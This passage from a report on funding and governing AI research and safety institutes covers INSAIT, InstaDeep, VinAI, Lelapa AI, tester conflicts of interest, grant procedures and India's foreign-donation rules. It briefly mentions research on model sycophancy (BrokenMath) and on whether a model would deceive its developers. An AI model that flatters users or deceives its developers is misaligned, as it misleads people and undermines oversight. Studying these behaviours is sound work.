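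The legal basis is a short decree, the Bulgarian Council of Ministers' *Постановление № 56 от 18 февруари 2021 г. за откриване на Институт* (2021). It opened the institute inside Sofia University and allows internationally established researchers to sit on its governing bodies. INSAIT therefore relies on the university's legal personality, but as a special unit it has its own regulations and boards, so its founders did not have to accept the university's usual management. Four professors and technology entrepreneurs from the United States, Switzerland and Israel make up the supervisory board, which Vechev chairs.

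An international agreement, which parliament ratified in late 2021, backs the state's funding of INSAIT. According to figures from the education minister in Nova's *Държавата ще има представител в управлението на INSAIT* (2026), the state committed €85.1 million for 2021–2030 but had paid only €28.6 million, about a third, by the end of 2025, halfway through the period. The original plan was for 17 million leva (about €8.7 million) a year, and INSAIT has received an average of €5.7 million. To keep its promise, the state would now have to pay about €11.3 million a year until 2030, roughly double its average so far. Research began only in 2022, which may explain part of the shortfall. Even so, it would be risky for a founder with a ten-year government commitment to hire as if the full sum were already available.

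INSAIT also says it has attracted about €65 million from companies and European funds, compared with €30.6 million from the state since its founding. According to 24 Chasa's *За четири години INSAIT е привлякъл над 65 млн. евро за България*, however, almost €45 million of the larger sum is for an AI computing centre and goes to Sofia Tech Park, which developed the bid jointly with INSAIT. The remaining €20 million or so includes €12.5 million from companies such as Google, Amazon, Toyota and the Bulgarian web host SiteGround. This is a lot for a new institute, but the Bulgarian state is still its largest source of money.

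INSAIT tries to outbid foreign universities for faculty, whereas NAAMII borrows senior people from them. In an advertisement with a January 2024 deadline, INSAIT offered at least €100,000 a year to tenure-track professors and €150,000 to tenured ones, plus a signing bonus, in Bulgaria, which has a flat 10% income tax. A later advertisement, *Tenure-Track / Tenured Faculty in Theoretical Computer Science, Algorithms, and Complexity*, also promises scientific autonomy, minimal teaching and a large budget for hiring postdocs and doctoral students. INSAIT (2025) announced that selected new professors can spend a year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on full INSAIT pay.

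By its own account, INSAIT published over 200 papers at leading venues in a little over four years and drew more than 10,000 applications from foreigners for internships, doctoral places and research posts. INSAIT's *A Historic Achievement for Bulgaria* (2026) reports that Bernhard Haeupler, a researcher at the institute, won an externally judged €2.5 million grant from the European Research Council. It was Bulgaria's first in engineering and the natural sciences, after 171 failed applications. INSAIT also built BgGPT, an open language model for Bulgarian, which the national audit office and revenue agency use in joint projects.

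**Safety research.** INSAIT's *Secure and Trustworthy AI* lists five topics, which are resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, privacy, fairness, fact-checking, and watermarks that identify AI-generated text and images. All five fit a broad definition of AI safety, but none deals directly with loss of human control. Two other projects are closer to the evaluation work that safety organisations do. In October 2024, INSAIT, ETH Zurich and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, which translates the requirements of the EU's AI Act into technical tests for language models (INSAIT 2024). The free test suite now has at least 23 benchmarks (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, *COMPL-AI*). The second project, BrokenMath, measures sycophancy in mathematical proofs, meaning a model's tendency to go along with a user who is wrong. It earned a Spotlight distinction at the machine-learning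 conference ICML in 2026, according to INSAIT's *News and Events*.

INSAIT's independence came under pressure in late November 2026. The technology entrepreneur Dobroslav Dimitrov accused its management of a lack of transparency. Dir.bg's *Държавата увеличава участието си в управлението на института INSAIT* reports his claims that only eight of its 39 doctoral students were Bulgarian and that companies based on its research were registered in Switzerland and Britain, with no share for the Bulgarian state. INSAIT replies that it doesn't transfer its work to companies its researchers have founded, and that it has passed a financial audit. Prosecutors ordered a police check on 30 November. Fakti's *The state is increasing its participation in the management of INSAIT* notes that ordering a check does not establish any violation.

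Two days later INSAIT agreed to publish all its accounts and accept a state representative on its board. Vechev said nobody had asked for publication before. The accounts had gone to the Swiss partners, the university and the education ministry. That was enough for the people who governed INSAIT, but not for the public, which was paying for it. One extra vote on a board of five wouldn't give the government control, though how the government will choose its representative is still undecided.

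The row over doctoral students reflects an ambiguity that existed from the start. In 2022 Vechev expected at least half of them to be Bulgarian. An institute that hires the best applicants worldwide may end up with few locals, especially in a small country, and taxpayers may reasonably ask what they get for their money. The country gains senior researchers it would otherwise lack if the foreigners stay and train Bulgarians, but if they leave after their doctorates, it has mostly paid for papers.

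INSAIT would probably survive legally without Vechev, since Sofia University would still house it, the agreement would still bind the state, and its professors would still have posts. But Vechev's reputation brought in the Swiss partners, who made recruiting easier. A successor without that reputation would find it harder to defend the institute's autonomy in a dispute like this one.

### What carries over to AI safety

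NAAMII's use of scholars abroad is the easiest part of its model to copy. It addresses the shortage of supervisors that stalled projects in East Africa, and it costs little. A safety researcher in London who comes from Colombia or Kenya could spend a few hours a week leading a small group in their home country, if someone there can handle daily supervision. The main constraint is the supply of such researchers. Nepal had a diaspora of machine-learning researchers, but many countries may have only one or two experienced safety researchers abroad.

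NAAMII's funding model is much harder for a safety institute to copy. A hospital can use a cheap test for parasites, and a company may pay for a model that reads its documents. Nobody in Kathmandu has an obvious commercial reason to buy research on whether an advanced model would deceive its developers. The benefits spread across the world, and the companies best placed to use the results are in San Francisco and London. A safety institute that starts without core funding therefore can't count on local contracts to support it through its first years. For example, the founders of Redarc Labs, a two-person safety lab in Delhi, take internships partly to finance their research, and they say in an appeal on Manifund that they have been promised an $800 grant.

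Some safety work has local buyers. A revenue agency that uses a language model to answer citizens needs to know whether the model leaks personal data or can be tricked, and a bank has similar worries. Regulation can also create demand. COMPL-AI is free, but the AI Act gives companies that sell language models in Europe a reason to care about its results. In countries with no such law, the market is smaller. A safety institute that relies on these customers would also face a worse version of Khanal's 2019 problem, because paid checks of chatbots could gradually replace research on risks that no client has noticed yet.

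Chopra's model does not depend on customers. A rich founder can pay for safety research as readily as for speculative work on the multiverse, and can start without a grant committee's approval. India, Brazil and Nigeria all have technology entrepreneurs who could afford a lab of ten people. But Lossfunk's short stays would do little to stop trained safety researchers from leaving for jobs abroad. Even two or three permanent senior posts would change that, though they would require a longer commitment from the donor.

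Few governments will copy INSAIT for the sake of safety alone. The Bulgarian state's average annual payment is about a hundred times the yearly rate of the grant that pays for BAISH's first staff, and it funds a general institute in which safety is one interest among many. It is more realistic to persuade an existing general AI institute to hire one or two safety researchers. The institute would be their legal employer, provide computers and colleagues who can check the technical work, and spread administrative costs across its other projects. The safety group would need its own money and some protection for its agenda, or the director could move its staff to better-paid work whenever a contract came in.

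Founders can settle who owns inventions at no cost before they have anything to sell. Lossfunk has a written rule on ownership, and Khanal publicly declares his shares in three start-ups he co-founded. Bulgaria is only now preparing a national mechanism, due in early 2027, for keeping part of the value of publicly funded research in the country. Safety researchers also produce test suites, monitoring tools and other things companies want, and a funder who paid for research in the public interest will want to know who profits from them.

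## Research companies and corporate labs

Most people who fund research want a product, a solved problem or a profit in return, though Paras Chopra can fund Lossfunk without wanting anything back. A company can offer funders these returns and spend part of their money on research, even in a country where grants are scarce.

Research companies and corporate labs have four main sources of funding. One is product revenue, which comes from selling the same software or service to many customers. The company can choose its own research questions, though managers will favour the ones that improve the product. In contract research, a client pays for work on its own problem, so it largely picks the topic. Venture capital investors take a share of the company, and their money can cover years of research before there is anything to sell. But a venture fund eventually has to repay its own investors,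 so it pushes for fast growth and then for a sale or a stock market listing. A parent firm can also fund a lab from its own budget. The researchers then don't need to look for customers, but the parent can sell the lab when its plans change.

InstaDeep, VinAI and Lelapa AI have relied on different mixes of this money. All three are general AI companies.

| | InstaDeep | VinAI | Lelapa AI |
|---|---|---|---|
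| Started | Tunisia, 2014 | Hanoi, 2019 | Johannesburg, 2022 |
| Main money | Clients and investors, then its owner | The conglomerate Vingroup | Investors and clients |
| Main subjects | Genes and proteins, industrial planning | Generative AI, computer vision, language | African languages |
| What happened to it | BioNTech bought it in 2023 | Qualcomm bought its generative AI division in 2025 | Still a small start-up at last report |

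### InstaDeep and its clients

Karim Beguir and Zohra Slim started InstaDeep with two computers and $2,000, according to The Star's *InstaDeep CEO takes AI from Tunis to London* (2024). *African AI pioneer InstaDeep ready for future after €500m takeover* (Thomas, 2024) reports from an interview with Beguir that the founders took no salary "for years". They tried website development and virtual reality before settling on AI. According to Today Africa, Beguir moved the headquarters to London in 2016 because Tunisian regulations made large funding rounds difficult, and one founder stayed in Tunis.

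InstaDeep's conference papers in 2018 led to offers of collaboration from DeepMind, Google and MIT. The investment firm AfricInvest led the company's first large funding round of $8 million, which Thomas dates to 2018 and Africa Private Equity News' *AfricInvest exits Tunisian AI company InstaDeep* to April 2019. A $100 million round followed in January 2022, with money from Chimera Abu Dhabi, according to its lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2023). Beguir says a Tunisian law for start-ups also helped by exempting InstaDeep from employer taxes for five years, which let it hire more people.

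Google, the German railway company Deutsche Bahn and the German drug company BioNTech owned shares in InstaDeep and were also among its biggest clients, according to Creative Collaboration's *Where we are today in biology AI is similar to GPT* (2024), a reposted interview with Beguir. Deutsche Bahn wanted software to plan its train traffic. BioNTech wanted early warning of dangerous COVID-19 variants. It set up a joint AI lab with InstaDeep in 2020, and the two companies completed dozens of projects together.

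In January 2023, BioNTech agreed to buy the rest of InstaDeep for about £362 million upfront in cash and shares, plus later payments if InstaDeep met its targets (BioNTech, 2023). When the sale closed that July, BioNTech reported a total price of about €500 million and said InstaDeep had 290 employees (BioNTech, 2023). By October 2024, InstaDeep had over 400 employees worldwide.

InstaDeep's recent papers closely follow its funders' interests. BioNTech's *Form 6-K* (2025), a presentation to investors, lists six papers in Nature journals within a year, five about genes or proteins and one about quantum physics. It also lists three papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, for the 2025 NeurIPS conference. They cover problems such as coordinating many agents, which matters to a railway. None of the nine papers is about AI safety. InstaDeep has its own supercomputer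 and ran more than 15,000 experiments a month in 2025, far more than a volunteer group or a small institute could afford.

InstaDeep has also done work with little commercial value. Its teams in Lagos, Kigali and Cape Town built a system that uses satellite images to predict where locusts will breed in the next 30 days, and they report over 80% accuracy. A company with profitable clients could support some safety research in the same way, if someone senior wanted it.

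### VinAI and its parent

According to the Romanian news site IT Mania, former DeepMind researcher Hung Bui founded VinAI with the backing of Vingroup, one of Vietnam's largest conglomerates. Bui had a rich parent firm from the start, whereas InstaDeep's founders began with little interest from investors. VinAI worked on a wide range of subjects and built enough of a reputation that the American chip company Qualcomm (2025) calls it a leading AI research company. However, Qualcomm had a reason to praise VinAI because it had just bought part of it.

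Vingroup broke up its AI businesses quickly. *Qualcomm acquires Vingroup's AI subsidiary Movian AI* (Viet Hung, 2025) reports that Vingroup turned VinAI's generative AI division into a separate company, Movian AI, in late November 2024 and sold its 65% stake to Qualcomm four months later. The timing suggests that Vingroup created Movian AI to sell it. The chip company Nvidia bought VinBrain, a Vingroup medical AI subsidiary in Hanoi that was separate from VinAI, in December 2024, according to The Exchange Asia's *Qualcomm Acquires MovianAI, Vietnam's GenAI Unit Under Vingroup*. Neither sale price is public.

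Bui, the chief executive of all of VinAI, left for Qualcomm along with the division. Qualcomm wants to use the team's work in phones, PCs and cars. Researchers in a corporate lab can have a lot of freedom for years before someone in another country chooses their next research topic.

### Lelapa AI and its investors

Lelapa AI's founders include the engineer Jade Abbott and two academics, Benjamin Rosman and Pravesh Ranchod, who run an AI lab at the University of the Witwatersrand. The company raised $2.5 million according to an early 2023 Wired article reposted by The Broodle, or $2.7 million according to OfferZen's recruiting profile, *About Lelapa AI*. Even the higher figure is about a fortieth of what InstaDeep raised. The investors include Mozilla Ventures, Atlantica Ventures, Google's Jeff Dean and InstaDeep's Beguir.

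Lelapa planned to earn money by building AI for African businesses and non-profits. Its first projects included a financial advice bot for a South African bank and a translation service for mothers and health workers. Its main product, Vulavula, provides AI for African languages. In 2024 it released InkubaLM, an open model for isiZulu, isiXhosa, Yoruba, Hausa and Swahili, according to Mozilla Ventures. The model has 400 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by current standards.

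A small budget and local customers have shaped this research. Lelapa AI can't afford to train large models, so it studies how to get useful results from small ones. Its *Building resource-efficient AI solutions from Africa to the world* presents this skill as something the rest of the world needs. South African banks have customers who speak isiZulu, so there is a commercial reason to study a language that large developers have neglected. InstaDeep's biggest clients, by contrast, included two German companies and an American one.

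It is unclear whether Lelapa AI earns enough to cover its costs. OfferZen lists the company as having between one and 15 staff, who also receive shares. TechCabal's *Lelapa AI’s Jade Abbott is building AI that speaks African languages* describes the company as still building its models. Neither source gives revenue figures, so the original investment may still be funding some of the salaries.

### What a foreign purchase leaves behind

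Tech Safari's *Where's the door?*, an opinion piece on African start-ups, argues that nearly every important sale so far has left the local ecosystem stronger. InstaDeep is good evidence for this, at least up to 2025.

Some of the money reached the staff. InstaDeep set salaries according to the cost of living in each country but awarded stock options, the right to buy shares at a fixed price, on merit alone. Beguir says this made "a good number of millionaires" in Tunisia, Lagos and Cape Town, but doesn't give the number or the currency. The law firm CMS, which advised on the sale, counts about 174 investors and employee shareholders together, so probably only a small group made large gains. Still, options give researchers a financial reason to stay. In *Building AI Research Labs in Africa*, gabayae, who heads research at AIRINA Labs, considers keeping talented people a bigger constraint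 than funding or computing power. Non-profit institutes like NAAMII have no shares to offer, and in a company the incentive largely ends once the sale pays out.

InstaDeep kept jobs in Africa after the purchase and added some, opening an office in Kigali. BioNTech's map from October 2025 shows sites in Tunis, Cape Town and Kigali. Thomas counted Lagos among the offices in 2024, but it is missing from that map and from a list of InstaDeep's offices in Welcome to the Jungle's *Infrastructure team*, so the Nigerian office may have closed. It is also uncertain how many of the 400 employees work in Africa, the figure that matters most for the countries concerned.

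New firms have benefited too. Beguir has invested in Thunder Code, a software-testing start-up, as have former employees of Expensya who made money when that start-up was sold, according to Tech Economy. He invested in Lelapa before BioNTech completed its purchase of InstaDeep, so that investment shouldn't count as an effect of the payout. In January 2026 he told the governor of Tataouine, in southern Tunisia, about planned AI investments worth several million dinars (reported as several billion millimes, at 1,000 to the dinar), according to Tunisie Numérique's *Tunisia* (2026). InstaDeep also sponsored a student AI event in Tunis in May 2025.

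The main drawback is loss of control, which may only show up years later. Beguir says InstaDeep is operationally independent and attributes this to trust built up with BioNTech over years of joint work. But BioNTech's founders, Ugur Sahin and Özlem Türeci, with whom he built that trust, will move to a new company by the end of 2026. BioNTech is also concentrating on drugs in late-stage development (BioNTech, 2026), while InstaDeep's protein design work belongs mostly to the early stages.

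BioNTech is also short of revenue as vaccine sales fall. It plans to cut up to 1,860 jobs, nearly 22% of its workforce, and hopes to save up to €500 million a year, about the total it agreed to pay for InstaDeep, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *BioNTech to cut up to 1860 jobs and end COVID vaccine production* (2026). The announced closures are production sites in Germany and Singapore. DW reports that one of them belonged to CureVac, a rival BioNTech had recently bought, and that the mayor of Tübingen accused BioNTech of a "buy first, then kill" strategy. InstaDeep isn't among the closures, but a research office in Tunis would have less political protection than a German factory.

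Vietnam's position is harder to judge. Qualcomm is combining VinAI's research and development with its own, according to VietNamNet. Vietnam could gain if Qualcomm keeps the team in Hanoi, hires more people and lets them publish. If the best researchers follow Bui into an international company and move abroad, the country will have lost its clearest example of an anchor institution in AI. Vingroup received the proceeds from the 65% stake and can spend them on anything.

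A sale could do a different kind of damage to an AI safety company by making its work less credible. If an AI developer bought a company that tests AI models, outsiders would have little reason to trust its assessments of its new owner, and competitors would be unlikely to let it test their unreleased systems. BioNTech's ownership, by contrast, doesn't make InstaDeep's protein models less accurate. Founders who take venture capital should consider the risk to their credibility early, since their investors will eventually expect a sale and large AI developers are among the most likely buyers.

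### Whether safety work can support a company

A safety company can sell evaluations, adversarial testing or audits, which check a system or organisation against a set of requirements. Its customers could be developers, governments, or businesses such as banks that use somebody else's model.

AI Safety Zambia, founded in 2026, offers to test AI systems for laboratories and companies, help ministries write policy, and train staff at institutions and universities. It also has a free service where the public can report voice-clone scams and deepfakes. According to the organisation, its founders have tested several Anthropic models and OpenAI models including GPT-4o and Deep Research. This experience could help them win foreign contracts.

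So far this is a plan. The website lists OpenAI, the Zambian communications regulator ZICTA and the web-hosting company Vercel as partners, but no paying customers or revenue. "Partner" can mean just that one organisation uses another's product. All four kinds of job and contract listed, from red teamers to engineers, are marked "Coming Soon".

Investors have backed related businesses in richer countries. Credo AI, an American company, sells AI governance software, which helps businesses manage their use of AI. In 2024 it raised $21 million from investors including Mozilla Ventures, which also invested in Lelapa, and this brought its total funding to $41.3 million. Trail, a start-up in Munich with a similar product, raised €1.45 million. These sums show that investors expect a market, but the money isn't revenue. Software can also reach many customers at little extra cost, whereas adversarial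 testing takes skilled people and has to start afresh for each new system. That makes testing closer to contract research and less attractive to a venture fund.

InstaDeep relied heavily on foreign clients, and a safety company in a small economy would probably have to sell abroad too. A tester in Lusaka could look for foreign developers who need to know how their models behave in Bemba or Nyanja, or how a fraudster might use them against customers of a Zambian mobile-money service. Few people in San Francisco could do that work well. But a developer may need it only once for each model and could hire the tester as a freelancer, so the demand might not sustain a company.

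Lelapa's approach may be more practical. A company that already builds language tools for banks has customers, computing power and staff who speak the languages. It could add safety tests as another service without needing them to cover its overhead. Research on loss of human control would probably still need grants.

### When the developer pays for the test

A developer that hires a safety company usually chooses the tester, decides how much access and time to give it, and negotiates what it may publish. The tester wants another contract next year, so the results can be biased even if nobody lies. The tester can accept a narrow set of tests, describe a serious weakness in mild terms, or agree to keep the report private.

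InstaDeep's biggest clients were also shareholders, an arrangement that would be much worse in a safety company. Relying on a few clients is also a problem, because the company can hardly risk offending any of them. Three testers at the $3,000 a month that organisers in Buenos Aires proposed for their own staff would cost $108,000 a year, so a single $50,000 contract would cover nearly half the payroll.

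AI Safety Zambia could face another conflict of interest if its plan succeeds. It might take money from a bank to test a chatbot, receive complaints from the public about the same chatbot, and advise the government on how to regulate it. It could reduce the conflict by publishing a list of its clients and having separate staff run the reporting service, though separate staffing would be difficult because it has not yet filled its first posts.

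The usual safeguards come from older kinds of auditing. The client pays a fixed fee whatever the result, and the contract lets the tester publish after the developer has had time to fix any dangerous flaw. The tester owns no shares in the client, discloses who pays it and limits how much of its income comes from any one customer. It also avoids selling advice on how to fix the system it is testing. Since 2002, American law has barred accountants from selling many consulting services to the listed companies they audit.

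These rules are easy to write down, but a new company with one large client has little power to insist on them. A stronger safeguard is for someone other than the developer to choose and pay the tester. A regulator could do this with money it collects from developers, or a philanthropic funder could pay for the test if the developer grants access or the model is already public.

A safety company can also reduce its conflict of interest by selling to the businesses that buy AI systems. A bank choosing between two chatbots wants to know their faults before it signs a contract, so it has no reason to prefer a lenient tester. Once the bank has launched the chatbot, it does have a reason, because a bad report would embarrass the bank as well as the developer.

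## Grants, budgets and fiscal sponsors

Research on loss of control over AI has few paying customers, so most of it depends on grants. Some grants provide core funding, while others provide project funding, which a group may spend only on a named piece of work. The money usually passes through several organisations that add their own rules and delays before it reaches a researcher in Cape Town or Bogotá.

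### From donor to researcher

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself. Its *Apply for Funding* page lists some open programmes but says that the organisation otherwise rarely funds unsolicited proposals and may not reply to them. This puts groups far from the hubs at a disadvantage, since a funder's staff can't approach a group they have never heard of.

Once a staff member takes an interest, an investigation usually lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. Complex and multi-year grants take four to six months. Senior staff then decide within a week or two. Over 99.5% of the grants they have conditionally approved went on to receive money.

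Coefficient Giving generally recommends a grant to a partner such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which holds money for donors, carries out the legal checks and pays the grant. For a foreign non-profit there are two kinds of check. An equivalency determination establishes that the group would count as a public charity under American law. Expenditure responsibility instead requires the donor to supervise the individual grant by making an inquiry beforehand, signing a written agreement and collecting follow-up reports, as the Council on Foundations' *FAQ* explains.

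Either process commonly takes 45 to 90 days, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. The applicant sends its founding documents and a list of board members and senior staff, and the funder checks those names against American sanctions lists. If the applicant already has an equivalency certificate, the funder can buy a copy and pay much sooner. That may be why the median wait for foreign non-profits in 2024 was 40 days. The median was 22 days for American non-profits and 76 for foreign universities, so a university host can slow a grant.

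The recipient must be a legal entity with a bank account in its own name, though it doesn't need charity status. Coefficient Giving prefers to pay in the local currency but will usually agree to another. The choice matters to a group that budgets in dollars but pays staff in pesos or rand, because the exchange rate can change a lot between the application and the last salary payment.

The award document sets the grant's start and end dates. Spending before the start date can't be charged to the grant, and a group must either return any project money left at the end date or ask for an extension at least a month before it. Coefficient Giving also limits indirect costs, such as general administration, to 10% of direct costs at universities and usually to 15% elsewhere.

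Foreign groups without American charity status often have to file short written and financial reports, which the Silicon Valley Community Foundation needs for its own legal compliance. Coefficient Giving's staff typically never see these reports and advise grantees to spend as little time on them as possible. Renewal depends on a new investigation near the end of the grant, which draws on what the group has achieved and on the updates it has given its contact, often every six months.

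A foreign non-profit can expect to wait roughly two to five months from the start of an investigation to payment. BAISH has a six-month grant, so it has to apply again almost immediately.

### Fiscal sponsors

A group can avoid much of this procedure by having a fiscal sponsor receive the grant on its behalf. AI Safety South Africa, which trains researchers in Cape Town, uses the American charity Ashgro, according to the fundraising page *AI Safety South Africa*. A foundation in California then makes its grant to an American public charity, so it doesn't need to exercise expenditure responsibility.

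The fiscal sponsor Ashgro typically charges 5–10% of a project's revenue, depending on the project's size and complexity, according to its *FAQs*. It handles accounting, tax and legal compliance, and accepts projects in most countries. A second sponsor charges about 7% of spending but looks for projects that spend at least $100,000 a year, according to *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. That minimum is twenty times the total AI Safety East Africa asked for in its appeal.

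Sponsors take control as well as a fee. Under full sponsorship, which Ashgro generally offers, the group legally becomes one of the sponsor's projects and its leader becomes the sponsor's employee. The sponsor also has ultimate control over the group's assets and liabilities, as *How to accelerate your new EA organization* explains. American charity law limits how much a sponsored project can lobby, which matters to a group that wants to help write its country's AI law.

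Fiscal sponsorship suits a new group that may not last, because the group can start work without spending months and legal fees on a charity it might have to dissolve. It is less useful for building an institution. If a charity in Delaware holds the contracts and the bank balance, the local group gains little experience of managing money, and a ministry or university at home may hesitate to sign an agreement with the group.

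The fee can also use up most of a group's overhead allowance. If a project has $100,000 of direct costs and its funder allows another 15% for indirect costs, an 8% fee on the $115,000 total comes to $9,200. If the funder counts the fee as an indirect cost, the group has $5,800 left for rent and all other administration.

### India's rules on foreign donations

A fiscal sponsor solves the donor's legal problem, but the recipient's government may have its own rules. In India, the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act requires an organisation to get either a five-year certificate or prior permission for a specific donation. India tightened its rules in June 2026, and organisations must now choose their purposes from a list of 105, name the states where they will work, and get government approval to change either (Sriram, 2026, *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026*).

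They must also have spent at least a million rupees (roughly $11,000) of foreign money over two financial years to count as reasonably active, and the government can cancel the certificates of those that haven't. A lab as small as Redarc in Delhi, which has been promised a grant of $800, would fall far short of that. Sriram argues that several of these requirements may exceed the rule-making power the Act gives ministers, so a court could still strike them down.

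Other restrictions date from 2020. According to the Council on Foundations' *2026 Amendments to India's Foreign Contribution Regulation Act (FCRA)* (2026), foreign donations must arrive in a designated account at one branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi. An organisation may generally spend no more than 20% of the money on administration, and it can't pass any of it to another organisation. A large Indian charity therefore can't take one foreign grant and divide it among several small safety groups, which would otherwise be an obvious way to support them.

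The new rules also require an Indian grantee to disclose the ultimate donor, even if the money came through an intermediary. An organisation with foreigners in charge generally can't register, so a founder who wants a well-known researcher from abroad on the board may have to make them an adviser instead. Policy institutes with foreign funding have to be careful about what they publish, because they can get into trouble if the authorities treat their commentary on current affairs as news.

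India had 14,449 active registrations for receiving foreign funds under the FCRA in July 2026, while 22,498 had been cancelled and 15,212 had expired, according to Outlook India's *What Do The New FCRA Rules Mean For NGOs In India?*. Parliament is also considering a bill that would let a government authority take over foreign-funded assets when a registration ends. Aaj Tak's *JPC रिपोर्ट के बाद लोकसभा में आएगा FCRA संशोधन विधेयक* reports that the bill was still with a joint committee in early December. If it passes, a foreign funder would have good reason to hesitate before buying an Indian institute a building or a computing cluster. Lossfunk avoids this problem because an Indian entrepreneur funds it.

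### Who was giving in 2026

For years, small AI safety projects commonly applied first to the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026. According to EA Funds, it had made over 820 grants since 2017 worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's outgoing head writes that other funders now make many such grants, and that awards to individuals and companies created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with only about $1 million. Most of the old fund's remaining balance will go through Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round in which several donors share a pool of evaluators.

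The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. Its 2026 main round included a Fairness Track of $2–4 million, whose aims include "empowering the global majority". Non-profits can apply from any country the United States doesn't consider an adversary, but they need charity status or a fiscal sponsor. The round takes six to eight months. Manifund works faster and on a smaller scale. It hosts public appeals and gives individual "regrantors" budgets of $50,000–400,000 to award as they choose, according to Longterm Wiki.

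| Source | Size | Open to new applicants in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, capacity-building | about $300,000 on average | Yes, at any time |
| Coefficient Giving, Project Tailwind | varies | Yes, for founders of new organisations |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $42,000 on average | No, closed |
| Transformative AI Fund | typically under $150,000 | Yes, at any time |
| Lightcone Commons | $15–25 million in the first round | Yes, with a round about every three months |
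| SFF | $14–28 million in the 2026 main round | Yes, but only for the next round |
| Manifund | from a few hundred dollars | Yes, at any time |
| AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | £50,000–200,000 | Unclear |
| AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | up to £1 million | Unclear; a second round was due in summer |

The average for Coefficient Giving comes from UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, which also says that grants often run for several years. This programme is the largest open one for most of the groups in Africa, Latin America and Asia, but it pays mainly for courses, fellowships, events and local groups. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* says that it is unlikely to give an academic lab general funding for research. A founder may therefore find it easier to fund another introductory course than the senior researcher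 its students will need. Project Tailwind looks like a better match for someone starting an institute, since it covers technical safety as well as field-building.

Two other Coefficient Giving programmes closed during the year. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* says its AI governance call ended in January, partly because staff wanted more time to look for grantees themselves. The second call offered $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect people's health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). Groups anywhere could apply until 21 August, and standard grants were $100,000 to $1 million, usually over two years.

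Britain's AI Security Institute accepts foreign universities and non-profits as applicants to its Challenge Fund. Its larger Alignment Project gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports over 800 applications from 42 countries and winners in eight, so applicants from at least 34 countries received nothing. AI developers pay for part of this programme, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Receiving developer money through a government body is safer than contracting directly with the developer, though researchers may still want to disclose the source.

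### What AI Safety South Africa received and spent

AI Safety South Africa has received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for general support and $134,000 from the British Challenge Fund for research on the science of evaluations, according to its appeal on Manifund. The general support grant is more flexible. At the $3,000 a month per person that BAISH proposed, it would pay three people for just over a year, whatever they worked on. The group has to use the Challenge Fund grant to produce the research it promised.

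The group put the cost of its three-month Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in early 2026 at about $20,500 per fellow and published the percentage for each item. The dollar figures below are calculated from those percentages.

| Item | Share | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | 46% | $9,430 |
| Accommodation, travel and meals | 19% | $3,895 |
| Research managers' salaries | 9% | $1,845 |
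| Fiscal sponsorship | 8% | $1,640 |
| Office space and other overhead | 6% | $1,230 |
| Retreat, computing and memorabilia | 6% | $1,230 |
| Buffer | 6% | $1,230 |

About two-thirds of the money supports the fellow directly. Computing gets 2%, or $410, which is enough for a fair number of tests on existing models but not for serious training. The budget has no line for the mentors, who work at universities and companies abroad, or for the group director's time. The total is therefore closer to the cost of adding a fellow than to the full cost of the programme, and it is sufficient only if a core grant already pays for an organisation to run the programme.

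The organisers call Cape Town a cost-effective alternative to British and American hubs. This is plausible because stipends, housing and food make up 60% of the budget and should cost less there than in London or Berkeley. However, the published grants don't allow an exact comparison. Open Philanthropy gave ERA, which runs fellowships in Cambridge, England, £1,876,458 (about $2.34 million) for two fellowship programmes and a conference, without stating the number of fellows. The same money would pay for 114 places in Cape Town. If ERA took a hypothetical 60 fellows, the grant would average about $39,000 per fellow, including the cost of the conference.

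The gap in core funding is wider. The London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre that houses other safety groups, received £1,268,000 (about $1.65 million) in general support in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*. This was about 14 times what AI Safety South Africa received. The London centre serves many more researchers, so the difference doesn't prove unfair treatment, but it means London, unlike Cape Town, can offer a newcomer an office full of experienced colleagues.

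### AI for Development

The UK–Canadian AI for Development programme is much larger than any of these grants. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) is contributing £53 million over five years to March 2029, and funding from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) brings the total to £63.6 million. In the first year, IDRC issued 34 grants, and 86% of the British money it spent went to research and its dissemination, 4.9% to running the programme and 9.1% to indirect costs, according to FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025).

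The same review credits the programme with 12 labs at public universities in 11 African countries, although it describes the Nigerian and Ethiopian ones as "soon to be established". With a stable base, Ghana's lab attracted a further €1.03 million from the French embassy and worked with Google, and its lead researcher contributed to the national AI strategy. Faruqui writes in *Three ways Canada can contribute to the global development of artificial intelligence* that the programme had grown to more than 100 million Canadian dollars and 13 labs by 2026. According to LIRNEasia's *AI4D Archives*, the programme also launched an Asian policy network in February 2026, with three years of support.

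Little of this is AI safety research in the sense of preventing loss of control. The labs and networks identify mosquitoes from the sound of their wings, diagnose crop diseases and build health chatbots, and the programme's policy work is mostly about rights and inclusion. Safety founders also can't simply send in a proposal, because much of the money goes to universities and regional hubs, which then choose smaller projects to fund. But the labs could host a safety researcher, as they have computers, students, and administrators who know how to handle a foreign grant.

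Even government funding can be uncertain. *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?* (Vota, 2026) reports that Britain has cut its bilateral aid to Africa by 56% compared with 2024/25. The only budget line for digital technology in its published plans is £70 million over three years. FCDO hasn't said whether that money includes AI for Development, so the labs can't tell from the published figures how secure their funding is.

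### Depending on a few funders

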